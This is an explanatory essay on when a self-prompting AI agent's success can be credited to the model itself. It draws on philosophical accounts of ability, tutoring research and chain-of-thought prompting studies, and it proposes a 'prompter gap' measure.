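# Self-prompting AI agents: when is success the model's own ability?

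## Ability, options and who writes the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. The input text is called the prompt, and whoever chooses it is the prompter. The prompter can be a user, a developer, another model, or sometimes the model itself. The same model can do badly on a task with one prompt and well with another. This makes it hard to say what a model can do, because a good result may owe as much to the prompter as to the model.

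Many models now work inside a larger program called a scaffold (engineers often say "harness"), which contains standing instructions, tools such as a calculator or a web browser, some kind of memory, and code that passes the result of each step back to the model. An agent is a model together with a scaffold that lets it act, see the result and act again. Agents produce a lot of text for their own use, such as plans, subgoals and notes. In a process called self-prompting, this text goes into later prompts and steers what the model does next. When a person succeeds by following a plan she thought of herself, people normally count the success as hers. Whether a self-prompting model should get the same credit, and how much still belongs to the people who wrote the scaffold, depends first on what it means to be able to do something.

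Take an invented case. A shop's ledger and its bank statement for March differ by 540. The owner gives a model both documents and asks it to find the error. The model replies that a payment of 540 is missing from the ledger, but no such payment exists. A bookkeeper then gives the same model the same documents with a different prompt. She mentions that 540 divides evenly by nine, which often means that somebody has swapped two neighbouring digits, and she tells the model to set every ledger entry beside its counterpart on the statement and look for the same digits in a different order. This time the model finds an invoice for 4,710 that somebody typed in as 4,170. (The strongest models of late 2026 would hardly need the hint, but the puzzle returns with harder tasks.)

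It is unclear whether the model was able to find the error before the bookkeeper helped. Nothing in the network changed between the two attempts, which suggests that it was. But the bookkeeper supplied the idea that solved the problem, and the model had shown no sign of having it.

### Three accounts of ability

Philosophers have long argued about the word "can", mostly because of free will. The best-known proposal, the simple conditional analysis, is that a person S is able to do X if and only if S would do X if S tried. G. E. Moore gave a version of it in 1912 with "chose" in place of "tried". Kittle (2023) recounts in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that later writers moved towards "tried" because choosing, wanting and intending each ran into counterexamples.

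The conditional with "tried" has counterexamples too, and Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* repeats the two most familiar. A good golfer tries to sink a putt, but a gust of wind carries the ball away. She had the ability, yet it is false that she would succeed if she tried, since she did try and missed. A patient in a coma would perhaps move her arm if she tried, because she would then be awake, but she isn't able to move it because she can't try. In the ledger case, the analysis denies the model's ability as it denied the golfer's, because in some thin sense the model did try under the owner's prompt, and it failed.

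Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, keep the conditional and loosen it. On their account S can do X if and only if there is some action A, practically available to S, such that S would do X if S tried to do A:

S can do X ⇔ for some A available to S: if S tried to do A, S would do X.

The action A need not be X itself. A golfer who misses was able to make the shot if a shot aimed a little further to the right would have gone in. A man with a phobia of red candy may be unable to take a piece even though he would take one if he tried, because taking it isn't available to him in the relevant sense. (Kittle argues that the account does not in fact escape the problem of the phobia.)

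Much now depends on what "practically available" means. In one example, Lizzie may press one of a hundred buttons, and only one wins a prize. The winner is the seventh button, which she can certainly press, but she doesn't know that it wins. Mandelkern and colleagues think it is natural to answer that it isn't clearly true that she can win. They make the point clearer by moving the panel into the cockpit of a falling plane, where only one of the hundred buttons turns on the autopilot. If the crew ask who can turn it on, Lizzie shouldn't say "I can". By default, then, an action is available only if the agent knows that it is a way of reaching the goal. On a more generous reading, a bystander who knows the panel can truthfully say that Lizzie can win because she just has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues call these the subjective and the objective reading.

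The bookkeeper is in the bystander's position. She can say that the model is able to find the error and only needs to be told to look for swapped digits, and on the objective reading she is right. This reading still doesn't make everyone able to do everything. Suppose Smith, an expert, and Susie, a small child, are throwing darts that are slightly too heavy, and neither knows it. Smith is able to hit the bullseye, because he only has to allow for the weight. Susie isn't, because no throw she could attempt would reliably hit. Similarly, some models would fail even with the bookkeeper's hint, so success under an expert's prompt does show something about the network.

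Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, drops the single conditional in favour of a proportion. On her "success view", S has the ability to do X if and only if S does X in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do X. The proportion is a fraction:

success rate = relevant situations where S intends X and does X ÷ relevant situations where S intends X.

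The required proportion of successes and the choice of relevant situations both depend on context. The coma patient does not count as having the ability because, with the coma held fixed, she intends nothing in any situation. The golfer keeps her ability because her success rate is still good despite one gust. Abilities also come in degrees, since a proportion can be larger or smaller, and neither of the conditional accounts captures this as directly.

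For the ledger the choice of situations decides nearly everything. Suppose a thousand shop owners bring such a problem to the model. Forty of them know the rule about nine and put it in the prompt, and the model finds the error for 38 of those. It also finds it for 62 of the other 960. If every request counts as relevant, the rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. If only the prompts with the hint count, it is 95%. (For Jaster such a track record is only evidence. What makes the ability claim true is the rate across possible situations.)

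She also has a case that fits the bookkeeper's prompt rather well. Ela can't do a handstand by trying to do one, because she doesn't know the proper method, but she reliably ends up in one when she tries to hit her feet against the wall. Jaster allows that Ela is able to do a handstand in a weaker sense, because some intention of hers leads to it often enough, but she still can't do one on request. The model likewise fails when asked to find the error and succeeds when asked to look for reordered digits. In both cases, someone who knows what to ask for instead can get the result.

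### General and specific abilities

Some of the disagreement about the ledger goes away once we separate two senses of "able". A tennis player standing on the service line with a racquet in hand has the specific ability to serve. At home, miles from any court, she has only the general ability. On Jaster's account, we judge a specific ability by holding fixed the agent's actual circumstances, including a broken arm or a missing racquet. For a general ability, we hold fixed only her stable features, most of them internal, and let the circumstances vary.

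A model's stable features are its weights, the numbers that training has set inside the network, while the prompt is part of its circumstances. One could then say that the model lacked the specific ability to find the error under the owner's prompt but had the general ability to find it. The evidence for that general ability is still limited, because a general ability is supposed to work across many circumstances and the model has so far succeeded in only one kind.

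*On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) shows that an ability can be general in two separate senses. The first is that someone can have it without having an opportunity to use it now, and the second is that it extends over a wide range of circumstances. In Kittle's example, four people can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs any heavy metal track, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music. All four keep their ability while the room is silent, so all four abilities are general in the first sense, but they differ greatly in range.

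A model that finds swapped digits only under the bookkeeper's wording has Marvin's sort of ability, and one that finds them under any sensible instruction has Margot's. But Marvin knows which song he needs. He has spent hours building a mental route through it, and he can put it on when he wants to memorise a pack. The model in the shop compares badly with him, because it is more like a Marvin who doesn't know that music helps him and who succeeds on days when a stranger happens to play the right song.

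### The model and its background conditions

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this literature to language models. They first define "the model" in the narrowest sensible way, as the network's architecture and parameters. The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), x₁, …, xₙ, and returns a vector z in ℝ^|V| containing a score for every token in the vocabulary V. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking the next token from the scores, the developer's hidden instructions, content filters, and any system that runs code the model has written.

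The prompt is also a background condition. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as a function that turns a query into an input for the model. For addition, the query is a pair of numbers (x, y), and one strategy maps it to "What is x + y?". In the shop, the query is the pair of documents, and the owner and the bookkeeper apply different strategies to it. Harding and Sharadin compare background conditions to the light in a room where a man called Kevin is sorting genuine Ming vases from forgeries. Bad light may spoil his performance without affecting his competence.

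A simple definition would be that a model is able to do X if there are some background conditions under which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin suspect that most people in machine learning work with something like this, and they reject it because it lets in coincidences. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, and nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. They therefore put the old conditional back inside the definition:

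A model M is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which, reliably across queries, M succeeds at X if the best explanation of its output is that it aims at X.

The inner "if" plays the same role as "if S tried" does for people. The authors speak of the model "trying" for convenience and make no claim about its inner life. Under their test, an output aims at X if it changes when the input changes in ways that matter to X, and stays the same when the input changes in ways that don't. In the example above, the model still answers 57 when 24 replaces 23, so it wasn't adding.

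The test is useful for the ledger. If the bookkeeper had named the faulty invoice, the model could have repeated her answer, and it would have kept repeating it after someone moved the error to another line. Her actual prompt gave a method, so to pass the test, the model's answer should change when the swapped digits are moved and stay the same when the columns are reordered. Harding and Sharadin admit that the test has limits, because for some tasks every change to the input matters, and behaviour alone can't always settle what best explains an output. Still, if the model passes reliably, then by their definition it was able to find the error from the start, and the owner's prompt just didn't bring that ability out.

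### Some conditions, but who finds them?

The definition requires only that suitable conditions exist. It doesn't matter whether a bookkeeper finds them in two minutes, a team of researchers finds them after a month, or the model finds them by itself. Harding and Sharadin accept this and conclude that, to compare two models fairly, evaluators should look for the conditions that suit each model best, including the wording of the prompt. The makers of HELM, a large framework for evaluating language models, had declined to use such "model-specific incantations" because they saw prompts as a matter of user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do and what people can do with it are separate questions, and they leave the second for other work.

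For some purposes this is the right policy. Anyone who worries that a model might help design a pathogen should assume that somebody will find a prompt that works. The shop's owner, however, wants to know what will happen when she types in her own request. For that, the definition needs to be supplemented with what Harding and Sharadin call "deployment-specific" abilities. To assess these, one holds fixed whatever users can't change and varies what they can, which in a chat window is mainly the prompt. A model may have an ability in general and lack it in a given deployment. But the prompts that are likely in that deployment depend on who is typing, so the question about the user comes up again.

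Claims about what models can do may often be claims about users. Mandelkern and colleagues consider the claim that an elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds. Since an elevator doesn't try to do anything, they suggest reading the claim as one about operators, meaning that enough normal people could make the elevator carry the weight by taking some available step, such as loading the car and pressing "up". If "the model can find the error" works the same way, the bookkeeper's success supports it less than one would think, because only forty owners in a thousand know the rule about nine, which is hardly "enough normal people".

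The alternative is to ask which courses of action are open to the model itself. Philosophers call these options. Maier (2013), in *The Agentive Modalities*, takes the notion of an option from decision theory, treats it as basic and uses it to explain other abilities. Jaster objects that the notion is less clear than it looks, since on one reading of decision theory a man terrified of spiders still has the option of touching one. Mandelkern and colleagues rely on what an agent could reasonably decide to do, and concede that this may depend on what the agent is able to do. They say they aim to illuminate ability, not to reduce it to something else.

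For language models there is a more measurable proposal, which Harding and Sharadin make in a footnote. It answers a problem with their own definition. If training had worked so well that a model never attempted to write hate speech under any prompt, it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, and yet one would want to say that the ability was gone. They suggest borrowing the idea of a practically available action, and they measure availability by likelihood. An action is available to a model, in a given situation, to the degree that the model is likely to produce it. If Y(A) is the set of outputs that would count as carrying out action A, x the input and B the background conditions, then

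availability of A = the sum, over all y in Y(A), of P(y | x, B).

If the model starts to look for swapped digits in 3 out of 100 runs with the owner's prompt and 98 out of 100 with the bookkeeper's, the availability of that plan is 0.03 with the first prompt and 0.98 with the second.

This measure is an improvement because we can run a model a hundred times and count the results, which we can't do with Lizzie. But a highly available plan isn't quite the same as an option in the ordinary sense. If Lizzie had a superstitious habit of pressing the seventh button on any panel, winning would be highly available to her by this measure, but she still wouldn't know how to win. Likelihood is good evidence of ability only when combined with some test for coincidence. The formula also contains the input, x, which the prompter chooses. If a plan is likely only after the bookkeeper has described it, it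 was her option before it was the model's. The most useful figure is therefore availability under a plain statement of the task, which bears directly on the argument that a self-prompting model's options are its own. A rougher measure of the same thing is the gap between success under the best known prompt and success under the plain one.

### One agent run, part by part

With agents, it is again hard to say where the model ends, because much of what surrounds the network stays the same from one task to the next. Harding and Sharadin propose a "fixed point" view, on which it makes sense to treat a feature of the scaffolding as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations of that model. On this view, prompts are not part of the model, because evaluators vary them all the time. When a scaffold links many model calls in complicated ways, Harding and Sharadin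 are inclined to say that it changes the architecture and creates a new model. They regard the choice as largely a matter of convention.

This rule is sensible for reporting what a test has measured, but poor for assigning credit. If a company offers its network only inside one scaffold, the scaffold never varies, so the work of the person who wrote it counts as part of "the model". If the company later releases the weights and other people write their own scaffolds, the same work counts as a background condition, although the network has not changed. When assigning credit, it is safer to use "model" only for the network and to list everything else separately.

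In another version of the ledger example, the owner gives the problem to an agent, also invented, and types a single sentence.

| Part of the run | What it consists of | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained network | The company that trained it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions: use the tools, verify the result before answering | The scaffold's author |
| Tools | A file reader and a calculator | The scaffold's author |
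| Loop | Code that runs each tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, at most 50 times | The scaffold's author |
| Task | "The March ledger and bank statement differ by 540. Find the error." | The owner |
| Plan | Add up both documents again, then compare them entry by entry | The model |
| Subgoals | Once the sums prove correct: 540 divides by nine, so look for swapped digits | The model |
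| Check | Change 4,170 to 4,710 and recalculate; the difference is now zero | The model, on a general instruction from the scaffold's author |
| Decision to stop | The model ends the run after 14 calls | The model, within the author's limit of 50 |

The model filled in the rows for the plan and the subgoals, both of which the bookkeeper supplied in the earlier case. Credit for the check is harder to assign, because the author told the model to verify its result and the model worked out what that meant for a ledger. Without that instruction, an agent might have stopped at the first plausible invoice, so the author deserves some of the credit.

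Learning the rule about nine from other people doesn't count against the model's ability, just as it doesn't count against the bookkeeper's. The model presumably learned it from bookkeeping manuals in its training data. It would be different if the training data had also contained this ledger and its solution. Harding and Sharadin count a memorised answer among the coincidences that a test of ability has to exclude.

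Now suppose that the scaffold's author was a former bookkeeper and had added the line "If a difference is divisible by nine, look for swapped digits" to the system prompt. The log would look almost the same, because the model would still write the subgoal in its own words, carry it out and find the invoice. But the idea would have come from the author, who would get most of the credit for that row. The text an agent writes for itself isn't enough to tell the two runs apart. One has to read what was already in the prompt when the model began to write.

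## Human cases: the safe, the coached learner and talking oneself through a task

People often act on other people's ideas, and most of us have firmer views about who deserves credit when a person succeeds than when a model does. Human cases are therefore a good way to test the view that a plan counts as your own if you came up with it.

### The safe

Nora is standing in front of a locked safe. It opens with a combination of three numbers between 0 and 99, and she can turn the dial to any number. The combination is 61, 17, 42, but she doesn't know that. Is she able to open the safe?

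If the safe took a key, the answer would be easy, because she would need the key and doesn't have it. A combination isn't something one holds in the hand. Nora can already make every movement that the job requires, and what she lacks is information. Computer scientists who wanted programs to plan their own actions ran into this difficulty in the 1960s. Robert Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that an agent with a plan has to ask whether it has the information to carry the plan out, and not only whether the physical conditions are right. In its simplest form, the requirement is:

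Nora can open the safe ⇔ there is an action c such that Nora knows that doing c would open the safe.

The order of the words matters. Nora knows that some combination will open the safe, but there is no combination that she knows will open it.

Jaster discusses similar cases under the name "impairments by ignorance". In one, Klaus can play a C minor chord on request, but only if the request doesn't call it "C minor". He thinks of it as "the cool chord" and believes that "C minor" is the name for D minor, so he plays D minor when asked for C minor. Jaster argues that Klaus doesn't intend to play C minor *de dicto*, that is, under that description. But because the cool chord is C minor, he intends *de re* to play C minor whenever he intends to play the cool chord, and he nearly always succeeds. Since Klaus is in full control of his hands, Jaster concludes that there is a good sense in which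 he has the ability to play C minor.

The same reasoning seems to apply to Nora. In her situation, dialling 61, 17, 42 is the same act as opening the safe, and she succeeds whenever she intends to dial those numbers. Yet she is much worse off than Klaus, who can play his chord whenever he feels like it and is missing only a word. Nora has no reason to pick the right combination over the others, and by guessing she would pick it once in a million attempts. Jaster's proportion covers only the situations in which she intends to dial those numbers and leaves out how rare they are. If a model could follow a good plan but hardly ever thinks of it, we mainly want to know how often it does.

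Mandelkern (2024) argues in *Ability vs. control* that the two answers about Nora depend on how one divides up her possible actions. If every combination counts as a separate action, one of them certainly opens the safe. If her only actions are "open it" and "don't open it", she has one chance in a million. For a ten-button version of the autopilot panel, Mandelkern gives the corresponding chances as 1 and 0.1. He admits it is a problem that one could also divide the buttons into five pairs, which would make the chance 0.5, or into odd and even numbers, which would make it 0.2, because he can't interpret the question in either of those ways.

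These groupings are normal for plans, though they do look artificial for buttons. The plan "look for two swapped digits" is narrower than "find the error" and much broader than a list of every step. Anyone who says that a model has a plan available needs to say how detailed a plan they mean.

Suppose a locksmith now reads the numbers out. Nora's hands are the same as before, but she now knows which combination will work, so she is able to open the safe on any of these accounts. Suppose instead that, without help, she looks through the owner's address book and notices that the plumber's telephone number, 611742, has one digit fewer than all the others. She tries it and the door opens. She ends up with the same ability as in the locksmith case, but this time she found the combination herself. It is also reasonable to say that she was able to open the safe from the start, given an hour and the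 address book, because her own approach to problems led her to the numbers.

"Can" has a similar range of meanings for a computer program, and researchers had set them out by the end of the 1960s. In the weakest sense, a program can do something if there are instructions that would do it, whether or not the program contains them. In a stronger sense, the right instructions follow from information in its memory. In the strongest sense, its usual problem-solving method would find them once somebody had set the goal. The bookkeeper who found the right prompt for the ledger showed that the model could find the error in something close to the weakest sense, while a self-prompting agent that finds it from a one-sentence request gives evidence for the strongest.

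Nora could also spin the dial and open the safe by luck. Philosophers disagree about whether she was then able to open it, since many think that ability requires control over the result. Mandelkern once thought so too, and his earlier paper with Schultheis and Boylan treated an ability claim as a kind of guarantee. His *Chance, Ability, and Control* (2023) defends the opposite principle, which he calls Success: if someone tries to do something and does it, she was able to do it.

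Mandelkern's evidence is the way people talk about chances. In his example, a small child throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. He says there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock, and he expects others to agree. If ability required control, the chance should be zero, because nobody thinks she controls where the dart goes. To show that people aren't just giving the chance that she will hit the bullseye, he supposes that there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. The chance of a hit then falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit it stays at 0.1%.

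This is a good argument about single occasions, and on Mandelkern's view Nora was able to open the safe on that particular spin. But as he points out, everyone agrees that doing something once doesn't show a general ability to do it, so her success doesn't show that she can open safes in general.

### The tutor and the puzzle

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the word "scaffolding" to psychology. In the study, a tutor taught young children to build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. Scaffolding meant help that lets a child finish a task "beyond his unassisted efforts". The tutor handles the parts that are too hard, so the child can concentrate on the rest. The tutor is supposed to withdraw once the child can do the task alone, as builders take down scaffolding once a wall can stand. The scaffold around an AI agent usually stays in place for as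 long as the agent runs.

Wood and colleagues described six things a tutor does. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* divides them into three that concern motivation and three that concern thinking. For motivation, the tutor gets the child interested, keeps him at the task and stops him from becoming too frustrated. For thinking, she simplifies the task, points out what matters and demonstrates how to do it.

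This division helps assign credit. A child whose tutor only kept him interested and calm worked out the pyramid himself. If she also told him which blocks to start with and showed him how they lock together, much of the plan was hers, even though the finished pyramid looks the same. An agent's scaffold can help in both ways. Code that keeps calling the model until the task is done resembles a tutor who keeps a child at the table. A line in the system prompt about differences divisible by nine is closer to a demonstration.

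The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky measured what help adds by the "zone of proximal development", the difference between the level a child reaches alone and the level he reaches with an adult's guidance or with more capable companions (definition reprinted in OER Africa, 2024). Success with help shows something about the child, since a toddler can't finish the pyramid however good the tutor is. But it doesn't show what he would do alone, and the only way to find out is for the tutor to stop helping.

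Teachers have been too sure of how easily a tutor's skill passes to the child. In 1978 Wood and two other colleagues published an experiment in which they taught 32 children to build the pyramid, using four teaching methods with eight children each. Children who got "contingent" teaching, meaning more help after a failure and less after a success, did far better than the others. In *What it takes to tutor* (2025), Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, randomly assigning them to the same four methods and then testing them without help. The children who had received contingent teaching did no better than the rest.

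The new experiment shows that help that looks well judged at the time may leave a child no better at working alone than cruder help would. It doesn't show that tutoring is useless, because every group received some teaching. Smit told Hendrick that some well-intended help is really control. There is reason to suspect the same when an agent does well inside a scaffold that somebody has carefully adjusted to its weaknesses.

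### Talking oneself through a task

Small children often talk aloud to themselves while they work. Vygotsky (1978), in *Mind in Society*, describes a girl of four and a half who has to get some sweets out of a cupboard, with a stool and a stick within reach. She comments on what she is doing, decides the stool won't be enough, tells herself she could use the stick, and gets the sweets down with it. Children in such experiments talked more when the task was harder. Vygotsky thought the talk was part of how they solved the problem.

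Vygotsky also thought that this speech develops from children's appeals to adults. At first, a child who is stuck describes the difficulty to an adult and asks for help. Later, the child makes the same appeal to himself. In a passage collected in *Quotations from VYGOTSKY (1962; 1986; 1978)* (Shotter, 2012), Vygotsky states as a general law of development that children come to treat themselves as other people used to treat them. The speech eventually becomes silent, and adults know it as thinking in words.

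Suppose a boy called Leo builds a pyramid of blocks on Monday with a tutor who keeps telling him, "Big ones at the bottom." On Tuesday he mutters "big ones at the bottom" to himself and builds the pyramid alone. Most people would call Tuesday's pyramid Leo's own work, even though he guided himself with the tutor's exact words. The tutor deserves credit for teaching him.

Leo gets the credit because he came up with the instruction when he needed it and then acted on it. If he muttered the same words over a jigsaw, where they don't help, we would suspect that he was only repeating a phrase. We would also give him less credit if the words made no difference to what he did. Vygotsky noticed that very young children name a drawing after finishing it, while older ones say what they are going to draw before they start. Even if the words are the same, only the older child's can guide the drawing.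 An agent's notes to itself count as self-prompting only if they guide what it does, and sensible remarks in a log aren't enough to show that.

### Credit for success with help

Leo needed no help on Tuesday, but Nora needed the locksmith when he read the numbers out to her. Philosophers of knowledge have argued at length about people in her position. Virtue reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa and John Greco hold, in Vetter's summary, that knowledge is true belief that a person owes to her own abilities. Sosa calls this "apt" belief and explains the term by comparing believing to archery. A shot is apt only if it hits the target because it is skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another happens to blow it back, the arrow hits, but the skill doesn't explain the hit.

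Jennifer Lackey raised a difficulty for this view in *Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know* (2007). A traveller gets off a train in Chicago, asks the first adult he sees for the way to the Sears Tower, and receives perfect directions. He now knows the way, but he got it right mainly because the passer-by knew it. If knowledge requires a lot of credit, the traveller doesn't know the way, and the rest of us don't know most of what other people have told us. If a little credit is enough, it becomes hard to deny knowledge to people whose true beliefs are mostly luck.

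Greco replies that credit can be shared. A footballer receives a brilliant pass in front of an open goal and taps the ball in. The pass was much harder than the shot, but he still deserves some credit for the goal. He would deserve none if he had been looking the other way and the ball had bounced in off his head. The traveller is more like the player who tapped the ball in, since he chose a sensible person to ask and understood the answer.

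Duncan Pritchard accepts more of Lackey's point. He no longer requires the knower to deserve most of the credit, but her ability must contribute significantly and her belief must be "safe". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that a belief is safe if she could not easily have believed something false. Pritchard uses an example to show why safety isn't enough by itself. A man called Temp reads the temperature off a broken thermometer, while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily be false, but this is entirely because of the helper.

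Some scaffolds are a little like Temp's helper. Suppose a program discards every illegal move that a model proposes in a board game and asks again until it gets a legal one. The agent would never break the rules, even if the model didn't know them, so we can't tell from its record alone whether the model or the program deserves the credit.

Nora's case also shows the difference between having an ability and deserving credit for a success, which are easy to confuse. Once the locksmith has read out the numbers, she is fully able to open the safe and can do it again tomorrow without him, but she deserves hardly any credit for finding the combination. An argument about self-prompting has to deal with both ability and credit.

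### The argument in steps

The case for crediting a self-prompting model can be put like this:

1. What an agent is able to do depends on the options open to that agent.
2. A prompt that somebody else has to choose is not one of the model's own options.
3. A plan that the model writes for itself, from a plain statement of the task, is one of its own options.
4. A self-prompting agent sometimes succeeds by following plans that the model wrote in this way.
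5. In those cases, the success is the model's own.

Setting a task is different from solving it. This answers the most obvious objection, which is that a human still wrote the first prompt. A student who passes an examination doesn't share her marks with the examiner who wrote the questions, or with the invigilator who told her she had an hour left. Whoever wrote the loop that keeps the model working didn't come up with the plan, but they do deserve some credit for the result, rather as the footballer's teammate does, because without the loop there would have been no second step.

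The comparison with an examination also shows that the argument depends heavily on the words "a plain statement of the task". Students know that every question has an answer and that the course has covered the method, which is a considerable hint. Someone who gives a model a problem he has already solved may unintentionally give it a similar hint.

Another objection is that perhaps only the whole system has the ability, since without the scaffold the model can't open a file or keep a record of what it has tried. Sosa says something similar about sport, where a quarterback's successful pass shows his own competence but also depends on a wider competence that belongs to the team. The best reply is that the model and the system can both have abilities. A pianist can't perform without a piano, but we still credit the pianist with the ability to play. A claim that a certain product can reconcile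 ledgers is best understood as a claim about the whole system. But we can often tell from the prompts and the log who thought of looking for swapped digits. Measuring each part's share takes more work, because one has to swap the parts and run the system again. The objection is strongest against scaffolds that behave like Temp's helper, where removing the scaffold would reveal that the model had hardly any ability of its own.

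A model's planning can be its own ability even if developers trained it to write plans, though some people would credit the training instead. Leo's habit also came from somebody else, and Vygotsky held that much of everyone's thinking does too. If an ability had to come from nowhere to be one's own, nobody would have abilities of their own. This argument fails if the model memorised the solution to the problem it was given, and it is weaker if developers drilled the model on one narrow type of puzzle and it plans well only on that type.

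A model might also succeed by luck, writing the right plan for no good reason, as Nora might spin the right numbers. By Mandelkern's principle it would have been able to succeed on that occasion, but the argument is supposed to establish more than that. To check for luck, we can run the model many times and, as in the test for coincidence, change the task. If the ledger's difference were 500, which doesn't divide by nine, a model that understood the rule about nine would start somewhere else. If the model still looked for a single pair of swapped digits, its earlier success came from a habit that happened to suit the problem. A model that tries many plans until one works isn't relying on luck in this sense, provided it can tell which one worked. Similarly, it wouldn't be a fluke if Nora opened the safe by trying every combination in order, which would take about 58 days on average at ten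 seconds each, working nonstop.

The most serious objection comes from Nora's original situation. The right combination was among her options all along, but that didn't help her because she didn't know which one it was. Similarly, a model may be capable of writing an excellent plan and still write a poor one. One reply is that writing a plan and following it is already a way of choosing it, so the model did choose the plan in the agent's log, whereas Nora had not dialled the right combination. But this covers only the runs in which the model chose well. If it chooses the good plan once in fifty runs, saying without qualification that it can do the task would be misleading. To make this argument, we therefore have to measure how often the model chooses well.

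### Measuring the prompter gap

Suppose that there are several plans a model could follow for some type of task. Write s(o) for the success rate when the model follows plan o, and q(o) for the chance that it picks plan o when it gets only a plain statement of the task. Each run follows one plan, so the values of q(o) add up to 1. Then

self-prompted success = the sum, over all plans o, of q(o) × s(o).

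Best-prompt success is the largest s(o), which is what a user would get if she always told the model to follow the best plan. The difference between them can be called the prompter gap (a convenient name rather than an established measure):

prompter gap = the largest s(o) − the sum of q(o) × s(o).

Suppose two models can each choose among three plans, which succeed 90%, 40% and 10% of the time. The models carry out each plan equally well and differ only in how often they choose each one.

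| Plan | Success rate s(o) | First model's q(o) | q(o) × s(o) | Second model's q(o) | q(o) × s(o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.785 |

An expert who always prescribed plan A would get a 90% success rate from both models and might think them equally good. On their own, the first succeeds 41% of the time and the second 78.5%, so the gaps are 0.49 and 0.115. The second model also has judgement about plans, whereas the first still depends on its user for that.

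A model that fails at everything has a gap of zero, so a small gap is a good sign only when the success rate is high. The best prompt is also only the best found so far, and if someone finds a better one, the gap will widen even though the model has not changed. If the model is compared only with prompts that people have written, the gap can be negative. That would mean the model plans better for itself than anyone has planned for it, which would be strong evidence for the argument.

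Agents often get more than one attempt, and this can make the first model look much better. Let it try twice, choosing a plan afresh each time, and suppose that a perfect checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. The agent then fails only if both attempts fail:

1 − (1 − 0.41)² ≈ 0.65.

Some of the improvement comes from choosing a plan again. If the model kept its first plan for both attempts, it would succeed only 57.5% of the time. A second attempt also helps the expert's prompt, since plan A would then succeed 99% of the time. The gap with two attempts is therefore about 34 percentage points. It would be wrong to compare the agent's 65% after two attempts with the expert's 90% after one.

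The calculation also assumes a perfect checker, and the credit the model deserves depends on who supplied it. Nobody had to supply one for Nora, because the door either opens or it doesn't. A ledger comes close, since its totals have to agree. But for many tasks a person has to write the tests, or the model has to judge its own work. Suppose the first model judges its own answers, never rejecting a right one but noticing only 60% of the wrong ones. Two attempts then bring it to about 0.56 instead of 0.65. That improvement is the model's own, because recognising a mistake is an ability too. If a person wrote the perfect checker, that person deserves part of the credit for the rise from 0.41 to 0.65, just as a tutor who says only "not that one" has helped to build the pyramid.

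## Chain of thought: from a human instruction to a trained habit

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. In 2022, researchers got models to produce this reasoning by putting worked examples in the prompt or by telling them to reason step by step. By 2025, developers were training models to do it by default. Chain of thought is therefore a good test of the argument about self-prompting, because the technique hardly changed while the decision to use it passed from people to models.

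### Worked examples and a single line

In 2022, people usually gave a large model a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by the new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the examples. In a standard example, the question was how many tennis balls Roger has, and the solution gave only the answer, 11. Their version included the steps before the answer: Roger starts with five balls, two cans of three balls make six, and five plus six is 11. They wrote eight such examples by hand and reused them for nearly all their arithmetic tests. With these examples, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, a simpler collection.

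The same examples lowered the performance of most models with fewer than ten billion parameters, because these models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. PaLM's success is therefore some evidence of its own ability, much as the expert's throws show his skill even if someone has to tell him that the darts are heavy.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself mattered or the larger models only needed more room to compute before answering. LaMDA, another Google model, got 6.5% of GSM8K right with standard examples and 14.3% with worked ones. It got 6.4% when the examples led it to write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. So the written steps were guiding the answer. Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that had ended in a right answer and found the reasoning sound in nearly all of them.

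How much the result depended on who wrote the examples varied by task. Three co-authors each wrote their own set, and for school arithmetic the choice made little difference, with LaMDA scoring between 14.3% and 17.6% on GSM8K. But on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the three sets gave 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%. In another trial, the task was to reverse a list of five items. Two of the co-authors tried hard and couldn't write examples that worked, while a third wrote some that solved the task perfectly. The gap is like the one between the bookkeeper and the shop owner, except that here everyone was an expert.

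Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used no examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems instead of 17.7%. On GSM8K its score went up from 10.4% to 40.7%. The line is the same for every problem and contains no arithmetic, but somebody still had to find it. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 candidates on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than no added line.

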